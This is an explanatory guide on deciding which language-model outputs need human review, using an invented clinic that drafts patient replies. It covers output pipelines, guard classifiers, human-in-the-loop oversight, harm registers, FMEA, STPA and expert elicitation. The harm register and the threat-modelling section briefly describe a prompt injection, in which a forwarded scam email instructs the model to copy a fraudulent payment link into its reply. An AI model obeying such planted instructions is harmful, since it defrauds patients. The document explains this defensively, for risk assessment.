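# Deciding which language model outputs need human review, by likelihood and impact of harm

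## The parts of an output pipeline and the places a person can review

Organisations use large language models (LLMs), which are programs that generate text, to answer customers, summarise records and draft decisions. The text usually reads well even when it is wrong, and some mistakes do real damage, so many organisations have a person check outputs before they go out. Checking every output uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save, but mistakes in unchecked outputs reach the people who receive them. An organisation has to choose which outputs a person reviews, and a sensible choice depends on how likely an output is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be.

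An output type is a class of outputs with the same purpose, audience and consequences, such as replies about medication. A harmful output is one that would cause a harm on the organisation's list if the organisation released it and somebody relied on it. A bad draft still counts as harmful even if a nurse catches it in time. Likelihood, written p, is the probability that a given output is harmful. Impact, written H, is the loss if the organisation releases a harmful output, in money or another stated unit. Risk combines the two, and where both are numbers it is p times H. For example, a 1% chance of an error that causes 50 hours of rework is a risk of half an hour per output. Some frameworks, such as Singapore's matrix of probability against severity, keep the two separate. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood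 and severity of harm.

The example is an invented clinic with invented figures. The clinic uses a language model to draft 1,000 replies a day to patients' messages. Of these replies, 700 are administrative (type A), 250 explain routine test results (type B) and 50 are about medication or new symptoms (type C).

### From request to release

Suppose a patient writes that she has missed two days of an antibiotic and asks whether to double the next dose. The pipeline is the series of steps between her message and the reply.

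| Part | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Input check and router | The patient's message | A refusal, or an output type (here, C) |
| Language model | The message, instructions, and documents retrieved for this question | A draft reply |
| Control layer | The draft | Pass or fail on each fixed rule |
| Guard classifier or LLM judge | The draft, often with the message and written criteria | A label or score, sometimes with a reason |
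| Reviewer, for some outputs | The draft, the message, the evidence and the results of the checks | Approval, a correction or a rejection |
| Release and log | The final text and the results of each step | A sent reply and a stored record |

The control layer is ordinary software that restricts or checks outputs by fixed rules. The clinic's control layer could stop any draft that contains a link to an outside website, or a dose that differs from the prescription on file. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends fixed rules wherever software can test a property without relying on the model. Its examples include required data formats, lists of permitted destinations and limits on transactions. An auditor can read such a rule and see what it does. But fixed rules can't test whether a reply about a missed dose is good advice.

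That requires something closer to judgement, which a second model often supplies. A guard classifier is a model trained to score or label text for a kind of harm. The simplest design in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) returns either "safe" or the name of a risk category, and a fuller design adds an explanation. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), each stage of the filter returns a verdict (block, allow or escalate) and a confidence between 0 and 1. Both systems examine the user's message, but a classifier for drafts can return the same kinds of answer. An LLM judge, which does a similar job, is a language model prompted to assess another model's output against written criteria.

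*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, gives an example of a score. A checker compares a model's answer to a clinical question against a library of guidelines and finds support for three of the answer's four claims, for a score of 0.75. The minimum for this deployment is 0.85, so the answer goes to review. Where no library exists, the system can ask the model the same question ten times and check whether the answers agree, but this misses any error the model makes consistently.

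Escalation means sending an output to a person because a rule or score requires it. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, build it into a system that writes medication instructions. A failed draft can also be repaired or replaced. In *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, a checking program can have the model repair the answer and then release the new version after testing it, or it can send a fixed text instead.

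GOV.UK Chat answers questions using the British government's published guidance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a record of the pipeline in October 2025, for a four-week test with at most 2,000 users. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the software first searches each question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds one. A language model then sorts the question by intent and drafts an answer from retrieved pages. Another model call checks the draft's tone and quality and looks for advice that the service should not give. Only a draft that passes reaches the user. The developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, specifies that this last check returns either a pass or the numbers of the rules that the draft broke. The system keeps questions and answers for 12 months.

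No official approves an answer before the user sees it. The "human review" entry in DSIT's record is about the user, who gets links to the source pages and is encouraged to check them.

Deployed systems combine several of these checks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual order in production as low-compute pattern matching, then a classifier, then checks of business rules and format. Errors still get through. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that rules miss false statements that break no policy, and uncertainty tests miss confident errors. The log records what the system produced, but not whether it was correct. The patient with the antibiotic could get a polite, well-formed but wrong reply that passed every automatic check.

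### Where a person can step in

People can act at five points: when they decide what the model may do at all, before an output goes out, while the system runs, when they audit a sample of past outputs, and when somebody complains. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports a similar list that the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg gave at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl. She added that people may monitor every output or only selected ones, and that the law or a request from an affected person may trigger the monitoring.

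Most of these arrangements are either human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop. Human-in-the-loop means that a person must approve the output before it takes effect. Human-on-the-loop (sometimes called human-over-the-loop) means that a person monitors the system and can intervene, but does not approve each output. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish the two by what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a gate, and in the loop, if the output is held, or a switch, and on the loop, if it goes out anyway. A clinic that sends a reply only when a nurse clicks "approve" has a gate, while one that shows the nurse the reply for a short while and then sends it unless the nurse stops it has a switch, even though the two screens might look nearly the same.

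Others use "in the loop" more loosely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, include people who give feedback, label data or validate outputs. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, apply the term to everything from trivial monitoring to close interaction between person and system. A buyer therefore learns little from a supplier's assurance that there is "a human in the loop" without knowing what happens when that human is away.

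The earliest decision is what to use the model for. The clinic could rule that the assistant never drafts replies to messages about chest pain, and pass those messages straight to a nurse. If the router recognises the messages, this prevents all harmful drafts about chest pain without anyone having to review them. It doesn't prevent bad replies to the types of message the assistant is still allowed to handle. Baum and Laux treat such limits as a form of human-on-the-loop involvement if people keep revising them based on how the system behaves. Their example is a car's emergency braking, which people can adjust in advance but which acts too fast for a driver to correct in the moment.

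Approval before release lets a person stop a particular reply, even if they don't read it immediately. If the clinic holds its 250 type B replies until the evening and a nurse reads them in one sitting, the patients wait some hours, but the nurse can still stop any reply. Baum and Laux judge review by whether the person can act before the output takes effect. This matters even more for systems that take actions as well as write. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when a system does something irreversible before asking for approval.

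Approval also prevents only the problems the approver notices. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning, from ceremonial review, a formal sign-off. They found repeated warnings in the literature that review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to read or the text is fluent enough.

A person who monitors the running system watches alerts and totals, such as the share of drafts that fail a check. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes automated monitoring that flags possible safety and quality problems in the live chatbot for people to review. A person who reacts quickly may catch a bad reply before it is sent, but more often the first bad replies have already gone out. The person can then prevent more by switching off one output type or the whole assistant. For healthcare,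 *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) recommends that LLM judges screen outputs frequently and that people read the flagged cases and periodically check the judges.

In an audit, a person reviews logged replies after they have been sent. A doctor who reads last week's replies can prevent the same error next week, but cannot help a patient who has already followed a bad reply unless the clinic reaches her with a correction in time. An audit can also find errors that no automatic check flagged, as long as the auditor does not pick replies by their scores. However, a random sample of 20 of the clinic's 1,000 replies would include, on average, one about medication or new symptoms.

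The last point at which a person can review an output is after a complaint. Staff can then correct the advice, compensate the patient and look for the cause. But the patient must first realise that something was wrong, and someone who stopped a drug on bad advice may never link the advice to what followed. The patient also needs a way to complain. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that an operator can hold a complete technical record of an action while the person affected hasn't been told about it and has no way to get it corrected. In the studies that Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed, researchers covered enforcement and redress less often than any other side of accountability.

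### Control and oversight

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) sort such activities into control and oversight. Control happens before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight is supervision that detects failures, corrects them, or creates incentives to avoid them. It happens after the fact or at the level of policy and management. Under this scheme, the clinic's software rules and the nurse's approval are control, while audits and complaints are oversight. The decision to keep the assistant away from chest pain is policy, so it is oversight, but the software rule that enforces it is control.

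A supervisor who monitors an assistant and sees a run of bad replies can prevent the next one only with some means of control, such as a way to stop the assistant. Manheim and Homewood say more generally that oversight meant to prevent harm needs control.

The line between them depends partly on how one defines the system. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a quality inspector at the end. One manager may call it an automated process plus an overseer, and another may call it a single system with a human in the loop. Usage also varies between authors. Gaube and colleagues use "real-time oversight" for a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report on a patient, and they add two slower layers, in which designers watch for declining performance and compliance officers enforce rules.

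When an organisation chooses review points, the timing of a review matters more than its name. Correction afterwards may be enough where the organisation can easily undo the harm. Manheim and Homewood give the example of bank fraud, which banks sometimes discover late and still reverse. An organisation can often fix a wrong appointment time afterwards too, but it can't undo the harm from advice to double an antibiotic dose once the patient has swallowed the tablets.

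### What makes a reviewer effective

Putting a person at one of these points does not make the oversight reliable, as Mitchell and colleagues stress. The Dagstuhl seminar named four conditions for effective oversight: access to the relevant facts, power to intervene, self-control and fitting intentions. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) had earlier derived these conditions by argument in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They reason that a person can reliably avert a risk only if some action would avert it and the person knows which action that is, can carry it out and wants to. Their account of how review can fail is convincing, but it doesn't estimate how many errors a reviewer who meets all four conditions would catch.

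Access to the facts means knowing enough about the risk and what would reduce it. A nurse needs to see the patient's message and the prescription to judge more than the grammar of the draft reply about the antibiotic. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers running computer networks, proposes giving the reviewer, instead of a chat transcript, a bundle containing the proposed change, the completed checks, a plan for undoing the change and pointers to the evidence. Most of this also applies in a clinic, except that there is no plan for undoing a reply once a patient has acted on it.

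How much power a reviewer needs depends on what the system does. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a factory robot may need a stop button, whereas with a tool that recommends university applicants, a reviewer may only need to be able to disregard the recommendation and report problems to the supplier. They warn against giving reviewers powers that have no effect, such as a stop button that does not work or the authority to make decisions that the workplace ignores.

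Self-control includes the ability to pay attention as well as the freedom to act. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, adds to the difficulty.

Whether reviewers have fitting intentions depends partly on their employer. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. If the clinic judged its nurses by how many replies they cleared in an hour, a nurse who could see the patient's full record and had the authority to stop any reply would still have a reason to click "approve".

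## Listing the outputs and the harms each could cause

Before the clinic can decide which replies a nurse should read, it needs to know what harms each kind of reply could cause. It can list these in a harm register. The register also helps the nurse, who would otherwise have to guess what to look for in a draft.

### Why the unit is an output type

How much harm a false statement can cause depends on where it appears. A character in a short story can recommend doubling a dose of antibiotics without hurting any reader, but a patient might follow the same advice in a reply from her clinic. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) says that false information may be a high risk when somebody asks a model about politics and a low one in creative writing.

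A list of harms for a model in general contains many that don't matter for a given use. *Usage Governance Advisor* (Daly, Rooney and colleagues, 2024) describes an IBM system that starts from the intended use instead. In the paper's example, checking for toxic language would be excessive if the model only extracts names and other items from documents, but it makes sense if the model writes text.

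The model may also change while its purpose stays the same. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that suppliers update models after release and that organisations alter the instructions and documents used with them, so a system may have changed within a week of being inspected. A heading such as "Replies about medication" is still usable after such a change, but someone has to check whether the entries under it are still accurate.

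An overall error rate also counts mild and severe errors equally. In an example from *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), one model cites a wrong publication date and another invents an entire court opinion, and each mistake adds one error to the count. The kind of error also varied with severity in that study. Retrieval errors made up 71% of the mild mistakes, while fabrication made up 39% of the severe ones. A check that finds one kind may rarely catch the other, so a register should list each failure separately.

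### Filling in the register

The first step is to sort the product's outputs into types. A difference in purpose, audience or consequences is a reason to put two outputs in separate types. For example, a clinic's consultation summary for the doctor and the same summary for the patient are two types, because the doctor would probably notice a wrong drug name and the patient might not. But if the clinic had 40 types, it would see few examples of each, and the list would be hard to maintain.

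The clinic's three types are coarse. Some of its 700 administrative replies tell patients how to prepare for a blood test, and leaving out "do not eat beforehand" could do more harm than giving the wrong directions to the car park. Instead of making these replies a fourth type, the clinic decides to have software insert the approved instructions word for word, so the replies can stay in type A.

For each type, the clinic then asks what could be wrong with the output, who would be affected, how the output would lead to harm, and what would stop it. Each entry has to describe the harm as well as the error, for example "the reply is inaccurate, and the patient believes it, doubles the dose and becomes ill." If nobody can describe how the error would lead to harm, the entry probably doesn't belong in the register. Asking what would stop the harm gives a first idea of where the clinic needs a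 person, because a nurse adds little where software can compare the draft with a record.

This is part of the resulting register. Like the clinic, its entries are invented.

| Type | Failure | Who is affected, and how | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: administrative | Wrong appointment time | The patient misses the appointment | Software compares the time with the booking system |
| A | The reply contains another patient's details | The other patient loses privacy | Software gives the model only the sender's record |
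| A | Misuse: a scam email that the patient forwards contains instructions to the model, which copies the scam's payment link into its reply | The patient pays a fraudster | Software blocks outside links |
| B: routine test results | The reply calls an abnormal result normal | The patient doesn't seek treatment | Software compares the reply with the laboratory's flag; a nurse reads unclear cases |
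| B | Omission: the reply leaves out a repeat test that the doctor ordered | The patient doesn't book it, and an illness goes unnoticed | Software looks for open orders in the record |
| B | The reply is accurate but frightening | The patient and her family worry needlessly | An LLM judge checks the tone |
| C: medication or new symptoms | The reply advises doubling a missed dose | The patient takes too much | Software compares doses with the prescription; a nurse approves the reply |
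| C | Omission: the reply discusses a rash but doesn't tell a patient with a swollen face to get urgent help | Treatment comes too late | A rule sends messages with listed warning signs straight to a nurse |
| C | Misuse: a partner uses the patient's account to ask what she is taking | The patient loses privacy and may be in danger at home | The patient confirms her identity before the system sends medication details |

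Omissions need their own entries because they are easy to overlook. Every sentence in the reply about the rash could be true, so a guard classifier that screens for dangerous statements would not flag it. A check or a nurse can catch the omission only by comparing the reply with what it should have contained.

The last column lists candidate checks, which the clinic still has to test. For instance, a rule that compares doses with the prescription won't catch a reply that says "take two this time" without naming a dose, unless somebody wrote the rule to cover that wording.

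### Methods for finding failures

The clinic can't simply copy a register from the medical literature. Only six (20%) of the studies reviewed in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* analysed failures, and only one examined risks to patient safety. Failures may also be specific to the task, according to the review.

A team can start with a taxonomy, which sorts known harms into groups. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) uses a well-known one by Shelby and colleagues, with five groups: lost opportunities or resources; services that work worse for some people; damage to relationships, privacy or well-being; stereotyped or demeaning portrayals; and harm to society at large. The second group would prompt the clinic to ask whether its replies are worse for patients who write in imperfect English, which the register above doesn't cover.

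Derczynski and colleagues consider taxonomies valuable overviews but too broad for assessing a particular product. Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Harms*, arrange the harms from 200 papers by the stage at which they arise, including the energy used in training and the low pay of people who label data. Those two harms may be reasons not to use a model, but a nurse who reads its replies can't prevent them. A taxonomy also depends on the sources its makers used. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) built one from comments on Reddit, whose users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and warns that it probably underrepresents harms to older adults, a group that includes many of a clinic's patients.

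Derczynski and colleagues proposed Risk Cards in 2023 as an early attempt to connect broad taxonomies with particular products. Each card covers one risk and lists where it fits in existing taxonomies, who could suffer which harm and under what conditions, and a sample prompt and output. The cards describe risks rather than models, so different organisations can share them. Derczynski and colleagues advise against naming the model that produced the sample, because models change quickly. Each row in the clinic's register resembles a short Risk Card, with an added entry for what could stop the harm.

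Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older engineering method, works upwards from the parts of a system. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes the usual procedure. A team lists what the system has to do, how each part could fail to do it, and the causes and effects of each failure. The team then scores each failure for severity, occurrence (how likely it is) and detection (how hard it is to notice), and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number.

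Suppose the clinic scores severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, with 10 as the worst. It might give the advice to double a dose 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 7 for detection, because the error is hard to notice in a draft that reads well. If the clinic doesn't yet have software to check appointment times, it might give a wrong time 3 for severity, 7 for occurrence and 9 for detection. Multiplying the three scores gives 189 for both failures. A clinic that ranked failures by this number alone would treat an overdose and a missed appointment as equally urgent, so it should keep the severity score visible. The detection score helps with planning human review because the team has to consider whether a reviewer would notice the failure.

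*Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* notes that FMEA takes a lot of work and relies heavily on expert judgement. Some teams now use language models to extend the experts' list. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2026), Nair, Court and colleagues had physicists, quality engineers and software developers ask four models how a radiotherapy planning system could fail. A review of such work, *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), concludes that language models can suggest new failures and speed up the writing, but score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently. A clinic could reasonably use a model to propose rows for its register and leave the scoring to people.

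System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses an organisation wants to prevent. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies it to software that contains machine learning. A team using STPA identifies hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a loss, and turns each into a constraint the system must satisfy. For the clinic, a loss is an injured patient, a hazard is wrong dosing advice in a reply, and the constraint is that no such advice goes out. The team then draws the control structure, which shows who or what can direct or stop each step, and looks for ways control could fail. A nurse could fail to reject a bad draft, change a good draft into a bad one, act after the reply has gone out, or stop reading halfway through.

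STPA can find accidents in which every part works as designed. Suppose a patient asks to move her Thursday appointment and mentions that her new tablets have given her a rash. The router classifies the message by its first request, as its designers intended, and the model answers both points, as instructed. No nurse sees the advice about the rash, because type A doesn't require a nurse's review. An FMEA that examined the parts one by one could easily miss this problem. The clinic can prevent it by classifying any message with several topics under the topic whose type has the worst consequences.

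The same analysis can cover the software around the model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that assist with safety analysis. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged call to the model, governing rules that changed between runs, and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors. The clinic's equivalent of the last hazard would be a reply sent to a patient despite a failed check. STPA is labour-intensive, and engineers use it mainly where lives are at stake, as in aviation. The clinic might use it only for type C and for the routing that assigns messages to that type.

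Threat modelling deals with people who want the system to misbehave. The team asks who might gain something from the assistant, what they could send it and which step would let them succeed. Chaturvedi and colleagues list fraud, prompt injection and the extraction of training data among the harms of misuse. Prompt injection is text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction, as with the forwarded scam email in the register. OWASP, a software security organisation, puts it first in its list of risks for language model applications, and that list is a practical place to start. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) also includes the use of game theory to analyse what other players might do. Attackers also make an occurrence score unreliable, because a trick that has never worked before may become common as soon as somebody finds it.

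### Tools that suggest harms

Several research groups have built tools that use a language model to propose harms. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) starts with a grid whose rows are the people affected and whose columns are the system's problematic behaviours. For each cell, the tool writes the beginning of a short scenario, such as a hiring system wrongly rejecting an applicant, and people or a language model complete it with a possible harm.

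The researchers tried this on five uses, including the diagnosis of disease, with 98 crowd workers and GPT-3, a now outdated model. They obtained 4,113 responses and judged 7% not meaningful. For diagnosis, the crowd produced an average of 8.2 different kinds of harm per affected group, the model 7.7, and the two together 11.0. Some of that gain must come from having more answers, since the combined set had six per scenario instead of three. In most of the five uses, the mix of harms also depended on whether the system raised a false alarm or missed something, which supports listing omissions separately.

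Buçinca and colleagues also interviewed nine specialists in responsible AI, who believed they would not have thought of some of the harms in the tool's results. However, some warned that the tool replaces the problem of thinking up harms with the demanding job of reviewing them. The study didn't compare the tool with a method practitioners already use, such as a written guide.

*Farsight* (2024) compared three methods of identifying harms. The first is a tool that appears beside the window in which a developer writes instructions for a model. It shows news reports of related incidents, suggests uses and harms, and lets the user explore a tree that leads from uses to affected people to harms. The second is a simpler version of the tool without the tree, and the third is a guide that combines Microsoft's advice on modelling harms with the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues. Forty-two Google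 employees who wrote instructions for models each used one method, and twenty-eight of them later tried a second.

People listed about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide. Farsight had written many of these harms, and participants had selected the ones they would report to colleagues. The researchers also asked participants to list harms without help before and after using a tool. The average number of harms rose by 2.42 after the full version and by 3.00 after the simpler one, but fell by 0.14 after the guide. It is less clear whether the additional harms mattered. Seven raters scored all the harms for likelihood and severity, and their scores did not differ significantly between the methods. However, the raters agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (weighted kappas of 0.14 and 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement).

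Asking staff for a longer list of harms is of little use if they aren't interested in making one. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated "sticky stories", short accounts of surprising and severe harms from the user's own product. In one, a company's maintenance software neglects the lift that its only disabled employee depends on. They tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom had no particular interest in responsible AI, and who worked on their own projects. After a first task without stories, one group saw sticky stories and the other saw plainer ones. The group that saw sticky stories listed an average of 2.31 harms, compared with 1.31 in the other group, and found 1.38 new categories of harm, compared with 0.31. It also spent twice as long on the task (16.6 minutes, compared with 8.3), so the stories may have worked mainly by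 holding people's attention. Both tasks concerned fairness, so the results may not carry over to medical errors.

*GUARD-D-LLM* (Narayanan and Vishwakarma, 2024) uses 30 agents built on language models to assess a described use against a list of 30 risks and 95 sub-risks. Another agent searches the web for known problems with the components. Narayanan and Vishwakarma report no participants or comparison, so it isn't known how many harms the tool would add to a list made without it. They warn that it can miss risks in specialised fields, raise false alarms and lead people to rely on it too much.

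*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), a newer tool, matches a product with the most relevant of 2,034 past AI incidents. For a digital wallet, it picked a case in which users of a chatbot service could see each other's private conversations. The same incident would have been a useful warning for the clinic. GPT-4o rated the tool's suggestions above those of a simple text search in 86.2% of 246 comparisons. But the tool had been trained on GPT-4o's ratings, so this result partly measures how well it learned to match them. One author judged 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86%.

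Twenty-one people, mostly students and researchers, rated their own risk assessments more highly after using RiskLens. The study had no control group, so the ratings might have risen just because people took a second look. Their comments led the researchers to add 13 features for comparing products with incidents, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards. A tool like this can't suggest a harm that nobody has reported, such as an illness that patients never connected with bad advice.

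None of these studies measured how many harms the tools missed. That would have required following real products after launch and comparing the harms that occurred with the lists. The evidence supports using such tools to lengthen a list, but a clinic can't treat the result as complete.

### Who should take part

Designers working alone tend to think about how the product could break. Most participants in the *Farsight* test started with failures such as wrong summaries or invented facts. Fewer thought of misuse, people who never use the product, or harms that follow from other harms. They most often mentioned having difficulty imagining how different people would use the product. One participant admitted to first considering the effects of AI features from a very American point of view, without imagining that a government elsewhere might use one to monitor people's phones. *Overcoming Failures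 of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) suggests working through the people at risk, the ways they interact with the system and the system's problematic responses.

Experts can help make the list, but they may also narrow it. Tantalaki and colleagues argue that expert judgement can be biased and that lay people may point out everyday consequences that experts overlook. The researchers pay particular attention to passive stakeholders, who feel a system's effects but have no part in building or running it. For the clinic, this could be a daughter who manages her father's tablets and reads the clinic's replies for him.

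Sending everyone a form is unlikely to be enough. At the technology organisation where Nahar and colleagues observed meetings, one data scientist skipped the parts of a template on fairness and validation, and another team filled in its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied. This was only one organisation, but people could easily treat the official questionnaires that some governments use the same way.

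The clinic would do better to have a group examine real messages together, with patients' names removed. A nurse and a pharmacist should go through types B and C, and a receptionist should help with type A, since receptionists know which instructions patients misread. The group also needs a developer, someone responsible for security, the person who handles complaints and a few patients, including one who relies on a carer.

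The specialists Buçinca and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether to consult a harm-suggestion tool at the start or as a second check. Using it as a second check seems safer, because people who have just read a long list of suggestions may assume it covers everything. The group can write its own list first, then add the tool's suggestions and strike out those that make no sense for the clinic. It should record what it struck out and why, in case a later complaint shows that a harm it struck out belonged in the register.

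## Estimating likelihood and impact before launch

The clinic's register lists what could go wrong with each type of reply, but not how often it would happen or how much damage it would do. Before launch, nobody has seen the assistant answer real patients, so the clinic has to estimate both from the design, past incidents, people's judgement and tests.

### What the design shows

An organisation can judge some of the risk from a description of the system. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists factors that affect the likelihood and impact of harm in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (version 1.5, May 2026). The framework covers agents, which take actions as well as write text, but most of the factors also apply to an assistant that only drafts replies.

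| Affects | Factor | The risk is higher when |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Tolerance of error | The task needs great accuracy, as payments do, or important processes depend on it |
| Impact | Access to sensitive data | The system can read personal or confidential data, especially if it stores them between sessions |
| Impact | Access to external systems | The system can send data to outside services |
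| Impact | Scope of actions | The system can change data as well as read them, or has many tools |
| Impact | Reversibility | Nobody can easily undo what the system does |
| Likelihood | Autonomy | The system chooses its own steps instead of following a set procedure |
| Likelihood | Task complexity | The task has many steps or needs careful analysis |
| Likelihood | Access to external systems | The system reads material that outsiders control |
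| Likelihood | Outside provider | Another company supplies or runs the system, and the organisation can see and control little of it |
| Likelihood | System complexity | Several agents interact and make decisions together |

Access to external systems appears under both likelihood and impact because information flows both ways. An agent's errors do more damage when it can send data to an outside service, since it could leak the data or overload the service with requests. Errors also become more likely when the agent reads outside material, which may contain a prompt injection. Each direction needs its own safeguard. For the forwarded scam email in the clinic's register, blocking outside links limits the damage but doesn't stop the assistant from reading the scammer's instructions.

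The clinic's three types of reply share a model and a set of patient records, so they differ on only some of these factors. Replies about new symptoms need more analysis than replies about parking, and the clinic can tolerate fewer errors in them, so it can rank type C above type A. But IMDA gives the factors no weights, and the clinic can't use them to tell whether one medication reply in 50 goes wrong or one in 5,000.

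### Records and expert estimates

Past incidents are the easiest source of numbers. The clinic's complaints and error reports help estimate impact because they show what happened to patients after staff gave them wrong information. They are less useful for estimating likelihood, because a language model makes different mistakes from a nurse and the reports include only mistakes that somebody noticed. To calculate an error rate, the clinic also needs to know how many messages the reports cover. Thirty errors in 3,000 messages is a rate of 1%, while thirty in 300,000 is 0.01%. Narayanan and Vishwakarma also recommend consulting databases of AI incidents, but these show only that a failure is possible unless someone knows how often the same system ran without failing.

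For the rest, the clinic can ask people who know the work. Structured expert elicitation is a formal way to collect and combine estimates from several people. In the Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, experts give estimates with reasons, then revise them after reading an anonymous summary of the group's answers. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study typically takes three to four months and that each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a lighter version that a group can complete by email or in a workshop. IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

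Suppose the clinic asks three nurses, a pharmacist and a doctor how many of 1,000 draft replies about medication or new symptoms would be harmful if patients received and followed them. The guide recommends asking for a count because people misunderstand such questions less often than questions about probability. Working alone, each person writes down the lowest plausible number, then the highest, and only then a best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Each person also states how sure they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies within their range.

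The organiser then widens or narrows each range in proportion so that all of them represent 80% confidence, as Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) did in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. If the pharmacist's range is 5 to 40, with a best guess of 20 and 60% confidence, the lower end moves to 20 − 15 × 80/60 = 0 and the upper end to 20 + 20 × 80/60, or about 47.

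Next, the group discusses the anonymous answers to share evidence and find out whether people understood the question differently, for instance because one nurse counted rude replies as harmful. They don't have to agree. In a 2016 trial that Hemming, Walshe and colleagues ran on predicting future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, one participant used the discussion to correct an estimate of 60 starfish per survey tow to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. After the discussion, each person makes a second private estimate and the organiser averages them. If the clinic's five people finish with best guesses of 8, 10, 20, 22 and 40, the average is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. If their lowest and highest estimates average 5 and 50, the range is 0.5% to 5%.

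The guide advises asking at most 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. Asking about the likelihood and the impact of each of the nine failures shown from the clinic's register would take 18 questions.

Questions about impact are easy to misunderstand. Lorenz and Fritz had panels of language models, playing experts, repeat a study of ransomware. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. The researchers wanted an estimate of the payment, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from 30% of $550,000, which is $165,000. When the researchers restated the question to cover only victims who pay, the estimates came much closer to those of human experts. A nurse could make the same mistake by lowering her estimate of H because harmful replies are rare, and the clinic would then multiply by p twice. The clinic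 should ask her how much harm a harmful reply would do if it were sent.

### How accurate the ratings are

In the reef trial, 76 people estimated 14 quantities, and 58 of them took part in the second round. Pooled group estimates almost always beat individual ones, and discussion improved both. The researchers found no professional or demographic traits clearly associated with better first estimates, which is a good reason not to leave the clinic's estimates to its most senior doctor. These findings may not carry over fully to the clinic, because scientists had monitored the reef for years and nobody has experience with the clinic's new assistant.

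Experts also tend to make their ranges too narrow. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 93 experts gave ranges for four outcomes and were supposed to be 75% sure of each range. A well-calibrated person's ranges would contain three of the four outcomes on average. The median expert's ranges contained two, and the median layperson's ranges contained none. The clinic's own range of 0.5% to 5% is therefore probably too narrow.

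An organisation could test its experts on questions with known answers, but such tests usually have fewer than 20 questions. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* (Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson, 2022) shows that this is far too few to identify a well-calibrated expert reliably. For example, an expert whose 80% ranges contain the true answer 80% of the time in the long run has only a 30% chance of getting exactly eight out of ten right.

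Experts disagree even when they rate the same text. In *Between Help and Harm* (2025), two people scored language models' replies to users in mental health crises on a five-point scale. One gave the higher score in 33.2% of cases and the other in 6.8%. This imbalance suggests that they used the scale differently, so the estimates of a clinic with a single rater would reflect that person's standards.

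Experts are also scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that few people know both AI and the field in which the harm would occur. The participants considered using language models to replace or supplement experts, provided that the models follow a structured process like the one used with people. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) already uses the IDEA protocol with human and simulated experts.

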